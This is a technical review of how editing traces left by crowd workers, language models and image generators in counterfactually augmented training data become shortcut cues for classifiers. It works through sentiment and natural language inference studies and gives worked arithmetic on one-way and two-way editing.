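# Editing artifacts as shortcut cues in counterfactually augmented training data

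## What counterfactually augmented data is and how an editor can leave clues in it

Counterfactually augmented data is training data for a classifier that includes both original examples and edited copies of them. An editor changes each copy just enough to change its correct label. For example, one film reviewer complained of "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the film 3 stars out of 10. The editor made the review positive by changing "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8. The two versions form a minimal pair, which is a pair of examples that differ as little as possible but have different labels.

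A classifier trained only on original reviews will learn whatever goes along with a negative verdict, including things unrelated to opinion. "Horror" appears more often in negative reviews and "romance" in positive ones, though both words only name a genre. If the training set also includes a copy of each horror review, edited to reverse the verdict but keep the word "horror", that word no longer predicts the verdict. That leaves the editor's changes for the classifier to learn from. These should alter only the target concept, which is the property the classifier is meant to detect. If the editor also consistently changes something else, the classifier will learn that too.

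### The 2019 experiment

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, proposed the method under this name and collected the sports-film pair. They hired editors on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and the final data includes revisions by 518 of them. The instructions required that the new label fit, that the text stay coherent, and that the editor change nothing unnecessarily. Editors decided for themselves which changes were necessary. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 survey, warns that when annotators settle such questions by intuition, it is hard to say what robustness the data guarantees.

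The researchers drew 2,500 reviews from the film site IMDb, half positive and half negative, and ended with 2,440 pairs of original and edited reviews, 1,707 of them for training. They also edited examples of natural language inference, a task in which a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Workers took sentence pairs from SNLI, a large inference dataset, and revised each pair four times, rewriting only the premise or only the hypothesis to fit each of the two labels the pair did not have. After other workers checked the labels, 9,064 revised pairs remained.

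The table gives the accuracy of three sentiment classifiers, in per cent, first on original test reviews and then on revised ones. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. The linear model weighs each word separately, the Bi-LSTM is a small neural network trained from scratch, and BERT is a language model pretrained on a large body of text.

| Training reviews | Linear model (SVM) | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
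|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,707 revisions | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| Both together | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |

The linear model trained on originals does no better than chance on revisions, and the one trained on revisions does only slightly better than chance on originals. BERT's accuracy drops much less. On the inference task, BERT trained on original pairs got 72.2% of originals right but only 39.7% of the pairs with revised premises, where always choosing the most common label gives 34.6%. When trained on revised premises, it got 66.3% of the pairs with revised premises right but only 50.6% of originals. Models trained on revised hypotheses still got 71.9% of originals right.

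Classifiers could fail in both directions because they rely on things like genre or because of the editors' own habits. "Horror" goes with bad reviews among the originals and with good ones among the revisions, so a classifier that relies on the word in either set will be wrong in the other. Kaushik and colleagues also list scare quotes, as in a "deep" and "realistic" view, and sarcastic asides in brackets among the editors' common edits. A classifier trained on revisions might learn to rely on these, do very well on other revisions, and do badly on reviews that complain in the ordinary way. A classifier trained on originals would have seen few examples of either.

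Two side experiments suggest that both causes are present. In one, the researchers deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews, leaving text that was compatible with either label. The linear model and the Bi-LSTM, trained on this remaining text, still labelled 57.8% and 60.2% of intact originals correctly, so it carries some information about the label. BERT fell to chance. In the other experiment, the researchers trained classifiers to tell originals from revisions. On the reviews, BERT reached 77.3% and the linear model 67.4%, against 50% for guessing. Since a linear model cannot detect odd combinations, such as "horror" beside praise, it must have been using words that editors add or remove unusually often. On the inference pairs, BERT was barely more accurate than always guessing the majority class. These experiments don't show how much of the linear model's fall from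 80% to 51% is due to genre and how much to the editors.

### What a consistent edit does to the data

A follow-up paper, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), sets out a simple model of why the pairs help. In the model, a hidden cause influences two features, only one of which affects the label. Linear regression gives the non-causal feature no weight as long as the causal feature is measured exactly. If the measurement is noisy, the non-causal feature gets some weight because it helps estimate the causal feature's true value. The researchers argue that a network's imperfect representation of a text acts like such noise. An edit that sets the causal feature directly removes its correlation with the non-causal feature, whose weight then goes to zero.

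Counterfactual augmentation works only if the edit leaves irrelevant features unchanged. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) write the edit as two shifts, one for the features that determine the label and one for the rest, and their ideal edit sets the second shift to zero. Their set-up also makes it easy to work out what happens when the second shift isn't zero. Let labels be +1 and −1, and let an irrelevant feature average *m* in positive examples and −*m* in negative ones. If the editor flips every label and leaves the feature unchanged, the correlation in the copies is the opposite of that in the originals, and the two cancel. Now suppose the editor also shifts the feature by *s* when a positive example becomes negative, and by −*s* when a negative one becomes positive. The covariance between feature and label in the combined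 data is then −*s*/2. This doesn't depend on *m*, so the remaining correlation comes entirely from the editing, even if the feature was uncorrelated with the label beforehand.

### Shortcuts, artifacts and editing traces

The literature has several overlapping terms for features of this sort. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Here the word refers to the feature that the rule relies on, which predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the classifier. "Horror" is a shortcut in film reviews, and grass is one in photographs of cows. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) describes this in terms of conditional independence. Once the core feature is known, the spurious one still carries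 information about the label during training but not in deployment. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no single formal definition.

Annotation artifacts are patterns that crowd workers' choices produce in the data they write. The term comes from Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, they found that workers asked to write a contradiction tend to use "nobody", "no" or "never". Because of such habits, a classifier given only the hypotheses labeled 67% of SNLI correctly. Gururangan and colleagues also point to visual question answering, where people write questions and answers about images, and where several studies found that systems exploited biases in the annotation.

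The editor is whoever or whatever makes the edit. Crowd workers edited the IMDb reviews. In *RePair* (2026), a method for training search systems, a language model edits the text and a diffusion model (a kind of image generator) edits the pictures.

An editing trace is any regularity the editor leaves that is not part of the target concept. In text, it may be a word the editor overuses. In images, it may be visible or too faint to see. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a rival method that adds visible masks and textures to faces, which affect the predictions of multiple classifiers without changing the picture's meaning. A faint trace can arise when a generator's autoencoder slightly alters every pixel. A trace becomes a shortcut only when it predicts the label, which depends partly on whether examples were edited only from one label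 to another or in both directions.

### Three claims about a trace

Showing that an editor has left a clue requires separate evidence that the editing left a trace, that the trace predicts the label in the training data, and that the trained model uses it.

If a classifier can tell edited examples from untouched ones, then editing has left a trace. BERT's 77.3% accuracy at this task on the film reviews is evidence only that such a trace exists. Half the revisions are positive and half negative, so knowing that a review was edited doesn't help predict its label. To show that a trace predicts the label, one has to count how often it occurs under each label, or train a classifier on a part of the input that should not reveal the label. To show that a trained model uses the trace, one has to change it, or find examples where it is associated with the wrong label, and see what the model predicts.

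Joshi and He examined negation as a clue in the hand-edited inference pairs. Most hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't" were already contradictions in the original data, and the edits increased that share. The researchers then tested models on examples where a negated hypothesis was not a contradiction. Models trained on the edited pairs scored 49.6% on one such set and 55.7% on another, compared with 57.5% and 63.3% for models trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI examples. Part of that gap may reflect generally weaker performance, since training on the edited data also lowered RoBERTa's score on a broad inference test by 3.8 points, but the drop on the negation sets was about twice as large. The edits also strengthened the link between entailment and hypotheses that repeat the premise's words. However, models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on the test for reliance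 on that link, too low to show whether the edits had made the problem worse.

Even when an artifact predicts the label, a model trained on full inputs may not rely on it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) studied SNLI, where a model that read only the hypothesis reached 70% accuracy. They picked examples that simple hypothesis-only models got right, then rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed, leaving the hypothesis alone. A model relying on the artifact would still predict the original label. The full model, which read both premise and hypothesis and was trained on ordinary SNLI, was right in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, but in only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*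 (2023) examined more tasks and datasets and found that full models do sometimes rely on partial-input cues, depending on the task and the data.

Some of the variation comes from how easily a model can extract a feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial datasets in which they could set this availability separately from how well the feature predicted the label. When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If it was sufficiently more available, they relied on it even when it was the worse predictor, and deeper networks did so more. An image classifier, ResNet-18, likewise relied more on a large coloured shape than on a smaller, more reliable one. So the strength of a trace's correlation with the label doesn't reliably predict whether a model will use it. A weakly correlated trace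 spread over a whole image might matter more than a strongly correlated one that is harder to extract.

### From many editors to one

Few people now write these pairs by hand. *COFFEQA* (2026) traces the change from human-written counterfactuals to purpose-trained generators and then to prompted language models. Cost is an obvious reason. In 2019 the crowd workers earned $0.65 per revision, so 4,000 revisions would have cost $2,600, excluding checks. *Learning More from Less* (2026) reports generating roughly 4,000 pairs of charts for about $162, or 4 cents a pair.

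Poor quality slowed the move to automatic editing at first. In 2020, Kaushik and colleagues tried four automatic methods of flipping a review's sentiment. BERT trained with the results scored between 61.8% and 78.4% on Amazon reviews, compared with 83.3% for hand-edited pairs and 80.0% for unedited originals. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) generated reviews that outperformed hand-edited ones in some settings. *CF-VLM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) made one counterfactual for every image-caption pair in training sets of up to 8.6 million pairs, using a single language model for the text and a single image generator for the pictures.

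The 2019 data came from 518 people, and when two of them revised the same review, their edits overlapped by only about a quarter. With so many editors, one person's habits could have only a limited effect on the dataset. Datasets with fewer writers are more vulnerable to this problem, as *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) showed with three language datasets. In one of them, a single worker had written 24% of the examples, and BERT could identify that worker's examples with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.8.

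A language model is an extreme case of the prolific worker. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), every edit starts from the same prompt, with a slot for the target label. Models also have recognisable writing styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that identified which of five models had written a text 97.1% of the time, and accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased the texts. Changing the sampling settings barely altered a model's style, since a classifier could tell two settings apart at most ten percentage points better than chance. These texts were whole chat answers, whereas a counterfactual edit may replace only a few words, so we can't assume the same accuracy for edited pairs. Switching to another model doesn't necessarily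 introduce a different style either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers that had learned the giveaways in one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on those written by people.

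## Deciding what to edit: when the trace predicts the label

When a single model edits thousands of examples, it is likely to leave its trace in all of them. The person building the data may not be able to remove the trace, but can choose which examples to edit, and that choice determines how well the trace predicts the label. One-way editing changes examples only from one label to the other, for instance by removing the cow from photographs of cows. Two-way editing also adds cows to photographs that have none. The calculations below use this example and assume at first that a classifier can always recognise an edited picture.

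### One-way editing

Suppose someone has 500 photographs of cows and asks an image generator to remove the cow from a copy of each. The training set holds 500 unedited pictures with a cow and 500 edited ones without. Whether a picture was edited therefore predicts the label as well as the cow does. A classifier that learned only the editing trace would score 100% on held-out pairs, but in use it would report a cow in every picture, because none of those pictures would be edited.

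Adding 500 unedited photographs without cows weakens the link between the editing trace and the label. All 500 edited pictures still lack cows, but so do half of the 1,000 unedited ones. Someone who knew only whether each picture was edited could label all the edited pictures and half of the unedited ones correctly, which is 1,000 out of 1,500, or 67%. Always answering "no cow" also scores 67%, since two-thirds of the pictures now have none, so this figure makes the trace look less useful than it is. If the builder gives both labels equal weight in training, predicting from the trace alone scores 75%, against 50% for guessing.

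The edited pictures may also fail in their purpose of breaking the link between cows and their usual surroundings. Suppose 90% of the unedited cows stand on grass and 90% of the unedited negatives show sand. Removing a cow leaves the grass, so 450 of the edited negatives show grass. A classifier that relied on the background alone would get all of those wrong and score 63% overall. One that also detected editing could label every edited picture "no cow" and still use the background for the rest, scoring 93% without learning to rely less on grass.

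In some real datasets, the editing trace predicts the label. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, trained detectors of sexist posts on a collection whose only edited posts were non-sexist. Half the training posts were original sexist ones, a quarter were original non-sexist ones and a quarter were edited. Predicting the label only from whether a post was edited would therefore give 75% accuracy. Their hate speech collection had edits in both directions, with 5,096 hateful and 5,852 non-hateful edited posts. The same method would give only about 53% accuracy there, if the training sample kept the collection's proportions.

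Two-thirds of the unedited posts in the sexism training set were sexist, so a classifier that used the trace should flag too many natural posts as sexist. The errors fit that prediction. On tweets that mention gender, BERT trained with edited posts wrongly flagged 37% of the non-sexist ones, compared with 16% for BERT trained on originals alone. On HateCheck, a suite of purpose-written test cases, the rate rose from 32% to 49%. For hate speech, the false-alarm rate rose from 36% to 43% on tweets but fell from 24% to 8% on HateCheck. Sen and colleagues offer another explanation for the false alarms, which is that many edits change words for groups of people, so models learn to treat those words as signs of abuse. They didn't test whether the models used a trace, and the two training sets differ in topic, size and editors, so the pattern is only suggestive.

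### Two-way editing

Now suppose the builder starts with 1,000 photographs, half of which contain a cow, and the background matches the label in 90% of them. The editor copies each photograph and removes the cow from the copy, or adds one if there is none, leaving the background unchanged.

| Pictures | Cow | No cow |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, grass | 450 | 50 |
| Unedited, sand | 50 | 450 |
| Edited, grass | 50 | 450 |
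| Edited, sand | 450 | 50 |

Half of the 1,000 pictures with grass have a cow, and so do half of the 1,000 edited pictures. Neither the background nor the trace predicts the label better than chance on its own, so a builder who checked them separately would find nothing wrong. But grass usually appears with cows in the unedited pictures and without them in the edited ones. The rule "predict a cow if an unedited picture has grass or an edited one doesn't, and no cow otherwise" is right for 1,800 of the 2,000 pictures, or 90%.

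The rule still works fairly well for a model that recognises editing with only 88% accuracy. Such a model answers correctly when it judges the editing correctly and the background is typical (0.88 × 0.9 = 0.792), or when it misjudges the editing and the background is untypical, because the two errors cancel (0.12 × 0.1 = 0.012). The total is about 80% if the model misjudges all groups of pictures equally often. In general, if the background agrees with the label with probability *p* and the model recognises editing with probability *q*, the rule is right with probability ½ + 2(*p* − ½)(*q* − ½). The rule would score 72% with a cue as reliable as the grass and a model that recognises editing with 77.3% accuracy, as BERT did on revised film reviews.

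The rule scores 50% on unedited pictures where the background doesn't predict the label, however well the model recognises editing. But if the test pictures come from the same source as the originals, with grass behind 90% of the cows, a model that recognises editing perfectly will score 90%, and the problem won't show up in the test.

If the originals have no link between background and label, *p* is ½ and the rule is worthless for any *q*. Builders often can't get such originals, which is why they turn to editing, but they can change how often an edit flips the label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) analysed this choice for text in *Competency Problems*, assuming that no word should predict the label on its own. They modelled editing as a random process in which each word has some chance of being added or removed, and the label has some chance of flipping. If these chances are independent,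 a word does not help predict the label of an edited text in only three cases: it did not help in the originals, every edit adds or removes it, or the label flips exactly half the time. Adding every missing word to every text makes no sense, so they advise flipping the label about half the time, whichever words change.

Researchers compared two collections of hand-edited text. In the first, based on yes-or-no questions, the label flipped 43% of the time for the median word. Many words predicted the answer in the original questions, but almost none detectably did in the edited ones. In the second, based on IMDb reviews, every edit flipped the label, and words were about as strongly linked to labels after editing as before.

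In the cow example, this advice would mean that half the edits are label-preserving, changing something other than the presence of a cow. The edited pictures on grass would then divide evenly, 250 with a cow and 250 without, and so would those on sand. Recognising an edit would no longer help, but the edits would also no longer cancel the bias in the originals. Following the background would be right for 900 of the 1,000 unedited pictures and 500 of the 1,000 edited ones, or 70% overall. If every edit flips the label, the background alone is worthless, but the combined rule beats 70% once the model recognises editing more than 75% of the time. Flipping half the labels therefore leaves the weaker shortcut above that recognition rate, while flipping all of them is better below it.

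Flipping every label also causes a problem that doesn't depend on any trace. Joshi and He point out that whatever the editor leaves unchanged looks irrelevant to the label, even if it is relevant. This is likely when workers make the same simple change each time.

### What adding synthetic pictures can't fix

Instead of editing twins, a builder may generate whole pictures to fill the gaps in a biased collection. For the cow photographs, the builder would add 400 generated pictures of cows on sand and 400 of empty grass, so that each combination has 450 pictures. The background alone then no longer predicts whether a picture has a cow. But every generated picture on sand has a cow and every one on grass has none, so the combined rule is right for 900 of the photographs and all 800 generated pictures, or 94% of the total.

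Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, proved that adding synthetic data cannot completely avoid the problem. Let *Y* be the label, *B* the bias group (here, grass or sand) and *G* the source, real or synthetic. Their Theorem 1 assumes that one group is more common than another in one class and less common in a second. Here, grass is more common than sand among cows and less common among the rest. Under this assumption, *P*(*Y* | *B*, *G*) ≠ *P*(*Y*) whatever synthetic data one adds, so the label still depends on the combination of group and source.

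They prove this by contradiction. If the label were independent of the pair, real pictures on grass would make up the same share of both classes, and so would real pictures on sand. Adding synthetic pictures changes only the total size of each class. Let *T* be the final number of pictures with a cow and *U* the number without. Equal shares of real grass pictures require 450/*T* = 50/*U*, so *T* = 9*U*. Equal shares of real sand pictures require 50/*T* = 450/*U*, so *T* = *U*/9, which contradicts the first result.

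The result holds under a weaker assumption than the one they state. Adding pictures doesn't change the relation between background and label among the real pictures. If the label were independent of the pair, it would also be independent of the background among the real pictures. Any dependence between background and label in the real data is therefore enough, even if grass is the more common background in both classes, say behind 90% of the cows and 60% of the rest.

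Other limits of the theorem matter more in practice. It concerns counts, but a classifier that can't tell real pictures from synthetic ones can't exploit background and source together, whatever the counts are. The theorem also doesn't determine how strong the remaining dependence is. Adding 9,000 synthetic pictures, balanced within each background, to the 1,000 photographs would cut the best score from background and source together to 54%. The proof also assumes we keep every real picture and count it once. Keeping 50 photographs from each combination would avoid the result, but would throw away 800 of the 1,000.

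The other solution is to keep the real and synthetic data in separate training sets. Qraitem and colleagues train first on balanced synthetic images and then on real ones.

Their evidence that models use the pair is weaker than the proof. They trained a network on animal photographs and generated pictures that filled the gaps. On generated test pictures, it averaged 82.5% across all combinations of animal and background but only 68.7% on the worst one. A network that had learned "generated and on water means land bird" would fail on generated water birds on water. However, when the researchers added generated pictures that were balanced across backgrounds, which gives no support to a reversed rule, the gap was still 10 points (91.1% against 80.7%). Ordinary reliance on the background could produce such a gap, as could differences in difficulty between combinations. Real and generated pictures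 form separate clusters in plots of the network's internal representations, so these representations do differ by source, but the plots don't show that the source affects the network's answers.

### Traces that depend on the direction of the edit

The calculations so far assume that all edited pictures have the same trace. But inserting a cow can leave a different mark from removing one. In that case two-way editing doesn't stop the trace from predicting the label, because every picture with an insertion mark has a cow and every picture with a removal mark has none. With the 1,000 photographs and their twins, a classifier that could tell the marks apart would label all the edited pictures correctly, and by following the background on the rest it would score 95% overall. A classifier that detected only the insertion mark could still score 75% without using the background, by answering "cow"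 wherever it found that mark and "no cow" everywhere else.

Image generators have been better at removing objects than at inserting them. Canberk, Bondarenko and colleagues (2024), in *EraseDraw*, observed that earlier insertion methods often changed the whole picture, put objects in unrealistic places or got the lighting wrong, while removal worked very well. They therefore erased objects from photographs and trained a model to put them back.

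With newer editors too, added objects can be easier to detect than removed ones. *Order within Chaos* (2026) describes a detector that outlines the edited part of a picture, and scores it by how much the outline overlaps the true region, with 1 as a perfect match. The overlap was 0.37 for added objects and 0.19 for removed ones with the editor Qwen-Image-Edit, and 0.31 and 0.17 with Flux.1 Kontext. The researchers suggest that an inserted object contrasts with the fine statistics of the original scene, while a removal mostly extends the surrounding texture. Size may explain some of the difference, since the detector also did much better on large edits than on small ones. The researchers didn't test whether a classifier could tell an insertion from a removal, but a detector that finds one more easily is enough for the 75% rule above.

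In text, if editors add "not" to create a contradiction and delete it to undo one, the presence of "not" predicts the label. This is an example of the label-dependent shift in Joshi and He's model.

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, took the marks left by editing into account when choosing which pictures to edit. Their leading example is a tennis-racket detector that relied on people. It found 87% of rackets when a person was in the picture and 41% when there was none. Covering the person with a grey box in pictures that contain both, to reduce this reliance, would put every grey box beside a racket. The box would then predict the label, even though no edit changed a label.

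Their method, SPIRE, mixes different kinds of edit instead. If 90 of 100 pictures with a racket also show a person, but only 10 of 100 without a racket do, SPIRE makes about 40 edits of each of four kinds: removing the person or the racket from pictures with both, and adding a person or a racket to pictures with neither. Half of the removals leave a racket in the picture and half of the additions put one there, so the marks left by removing or adding an object don't predict the label. This stops working if people and rackets rarely appear together, because SPIRE then has to add objects to create pictures with both and remove objects to create pictures with neither. As Plumb and colleagues note, a racket is then present after every addition and absent after every removal.

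Even when neither the person nor the editing predicts the label alone, the two together do. The example has 200 originals and 160 edited pictures. A rule that predicts the label from the person in the originals, and reverses that prediction in the edited pictures, is right 94% of the time. We would expect this from Theorem 1, because the data still include all the originals.

SPIRE nevertheless raised accuracy on natural pictures, weighted so that the second object was uninformative, whether the original correlation was strongly positive or strongly negative. A network that had fully adopted the combined rule would have gained nothing on this test, because on natural pictures the rule amounts to relying on the person. The network's last layer may explain why this didn't happen. SPIRE worked better when the researchers retrained only that layer, which computes a weighted sum of existing features.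 A weighted sum of "person" and "edited" can't represent a rule that reverses what "person" predicts when a picture has been edited.

### Why a model might prefer the trace

In all the cow examples, the cow predicts the label perfectly, so a classifier that finds cows would do at least as well as one that uses the trace. A classifier may still learn the trace if the trace is more available, meaning easier to extract, than the cow.

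Hermann and colleagues studied availability with artificial data in which each example has a core feature and a possible shortcut. Each feature averages *μ* in one class and −*μ* in the other, with the same spread in both, so a larger *μ* makes the feature more predictive. They turned each feature into a pattern of 100 numbers, multiplied the pattern by a scaling factor and added the two patterns to form the input. A larger factor makes a feature more available without making it more predictive.

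The core feature's predictivity, or how often it matched the label, was always 90%. The researchers trained networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on 900 combinations of the core and shortcut features. The features were correlated, so even the best possible classifier would put some weight on the shortcut. The researchers measured how much more each network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did. Networks relied too much on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature, for example when its predictivity was 85% and its scale was 64 times the core feature's.

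A mathematical analysis of a simplified two-layer network gives a similar result. A linear network has no bias towards the more available feature. With ReLU units, a standard non-linear component, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of scale and *μ*. By that formula, the network becomes more sensitive to a shortcut with 60% predictivity than to a core feature with 90% once the shortcut's scale is about five times as large.

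The researchers also trained an image classifier to recognise birds while varying how well the background predicted the type of bird. The classifier relied on the background more than the statistics justified. Making the birds larger, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour all improved its accuracy on birds in unusual settings. They didn't test editing traces.

With one-way editing, the trace alone predicts the label perfectly, so whether the model relies on it depends only on whether it is more available than the concept. With two-way editing and a trace that is the same in both directions, the model has to combine the trace with the background, since neither is useful alone. Such combinations are harder for networks to learn. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), a small network could use an easy feature or one that required such a combination. It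 preferred the easy feature even when that feature had 80% predictivity and the harder one had 90%. So a model might well rely on a large, obvious cow rather than the combined rule, but it might not rely on a slight change of facial expression. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) measures availability by the number of elements in such a combination, which is only two for the background-and-trace rule.

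A builder can't measure a shortcut's availability once and treat it as fixed. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label. The measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another one.

Correlation was a poor guide to reliance in SPIRE's tests too. When Plumb and colleagues made one object an almost perfect predictor of another, accuracy on balanced pictures fell little or not at all for 5 of the 13 pairs they tried. In the full collection, their detector relied on the presence of people to find toothbrushes, although people were no more common in pictures with a toothbrush than in the rest.

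## Choosing a text editor: the traces people and language models leave

Dataset builders have to choose who or what will edit the examples, as well as which examples to edit. For text, the best evidence on the choice of editor comes from natural language inference, because crowd workers and language models have both written sentences for it under the same instructions.

### What crowd workers' sentences give away

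To build SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption (the premise) and wrote three hypotheses about it, one for each label. Whether a hypothesis follows depends on both sentences, so a classifier that reads only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always picks the most common label, which is right 34% of the time. In 2018, three groups found that it does far better. Gururangan and colleagues reached 67% with fastText, a program that looks only at which words and pairs of neighbouring words a sentence contains. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues reached 69% with a neural network (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*). Tsuchiya found the same weakness with Naive Bayes, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence (*Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*).

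The workers had other habits besides negation. For entailments, they tended to replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors". For neutral hypotheses, they added details that the premise doesn't settle, using words like "tall" and "sad". Length was also a clue. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (roughly, words) were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* reports that every SNLI hypothesis containing "nobody is" is a contradiction. But even the words that best predict a label are fairly rare, which suggests that the workers had many different habits.

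Some of those habits may come from the instructions, which illustrated the task with two dogs running through a field. The sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral hypothesis described puppies running "to catch a stick", and the contradiction described the pets on a couch. "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment in the dataset.

Gururangan and colleagues also split the SNLI test set by whether fastText had labelled each hypothesis correctly. They tested three full models, which read both sentences, and the best scored 93.4% on the examples fastText got right and 72.7% on the rest. The gap suggests that the full models relied on the same clues as fastText, but the first group of examples may also be easier for other reasons. Srikanth and Rudinger provide a better test by rewriting premises to change the label while keeping the clue. The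 full model mostly followed the rewritten premise.

Replacing human writers with rules doesn't guarantee clean data, because clues can also appear when nobody writes a sentence to fit a label. On six of the ten datasets Poliak and colleagues tested, the hypothesis-only model beat always guessing the most common label. One of the six was SPR, where a program built the sentences from templates. The model scored 86.6% on it, against 65.4% for that baseline. In five of the ten datasets, people had only judged ready-made pairs. On test data, the model beat the baseline by less than seven points in two of these and didn't beat it in the other three.

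The choice of writers matters too. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, all three of the strongest signs of contradiction in lay writers' sentences were negation words, compared with one of the three in experts' sentences. The researchers caution that they trained their classifiers only on lay writers' sentences, so the experts may have had habits that the classifiers could not learn.

A low hypothesis-only score can also mislead, because the test is informative only if the model has first learned from other hypotheses by the same writers. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports F1 scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33% expected from guessing, and treats this as evidence against simple artifacts. But on balanced data, a model that always answered "neutral" would have an average F1 of 17%, however many clues the hypotheses contained.

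### Language models under the same instructions

In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the SNLI instructions to language models. GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b each wrote hypotheses for a third of the training premises, producing 133,629 training pairs per model. The researchers dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels in a sample of 300.

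They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 72% of the human-written ones correctly, compared with 86% of Mistral's, 91% of Llama's and 96% of GPT-4's. Bad labels don't explain the high scores, since the researchers agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels in their sample and 93% of the crowd workers'. GPT-4 was the most accurate writer but also left the strongest clues, so a builder who only checked the labels of individual examples would have missed the problem.

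To find the words responsible, Proebsting and Poliak calculated *p*(*l* | *w*), the proportion of a word *w*'s occurrences that have the label *l*. In the human data, "Nobody" appears only 592 times, 93% of them in contradictions, and "sleeping" appears 1,747 times, 84% of them in contradictions. In GPT-4's data, "swimming" appears 16,281 times, 92% of them in contradictions. The phrase "swimming in a pool" is in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them if the three labels are equally common. In Mistral's data, "There" appears 16,707 times, 99% of them with the label entailment. In Llama's, "Someone" appears 4,092 times, and the share labeled neutral rounds to 100%.

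So the models' clues are no more reliable than the workers' best ones, but far more frequent. A Naive Bayes classifier using only the ten most informative words labelled more than 60% of each model's hypotheses correctly. On the human data, a ten-word classifier did barely better than always choosing the most common label.

Many of these words came from the prompt. The guidelines' sample contradiction was "The pets are sitting on a couch", and "The", "sitting" and "couch" are all signs of contradiction in Mistral's data. "Catch", from the sample neutral hypothesis, is one of Llama's signs of a neutral label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, an earlier version of the study, links this to language models' known tendency to copy from their context. The wording of a worked example in an editing prompt is therefore likely to turn up in the edits.

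The table shows how well BERT's hypothesis-only accuracy, in per cent, carries over from one writer to another.

| Trained on hypotheses by | Crowd workers | Llama-2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama-2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

Every figure is well above chance, so all four writers leave some of the same clues. Classifiers trained on Llama's or Mistral's hypotheses did at least 12 points better on the other models' sentences than on people's, but the difference was only 3 to 8 points for the classifier trained on GPT-4's. The classifier trained on human hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on human ones (72%). GPT-4 seems to have used some of the crowd workers' strategies, but more consistently.

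These models are old; the GPT-4 version dates from June 2023. Newer models may repeat different phrases, and the exact percentages may not apply to them.

### From new sentences to small edits

The models in this study wrote new hypotheses from scratch, whereas an editor making a minimal pair keeps most of the original wording. If the editor rewrites only the premise, the hypothesis alone can't predict the label, so any shortcut cue has to be in the premise. In Kaushik and colleagues' inference data, for instance, each hypothesis with a rewritten premise appears once with every label, except where a revision failed the checks.

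The choice of words at the point of the edit does carry over. To contradict a caption about hiking, an editor has to come up with another activity, and if a model tends to choose swimming, that tendency can show up in a single word. Human editors showed a similar tendency in the negations that Joshi and He counted.

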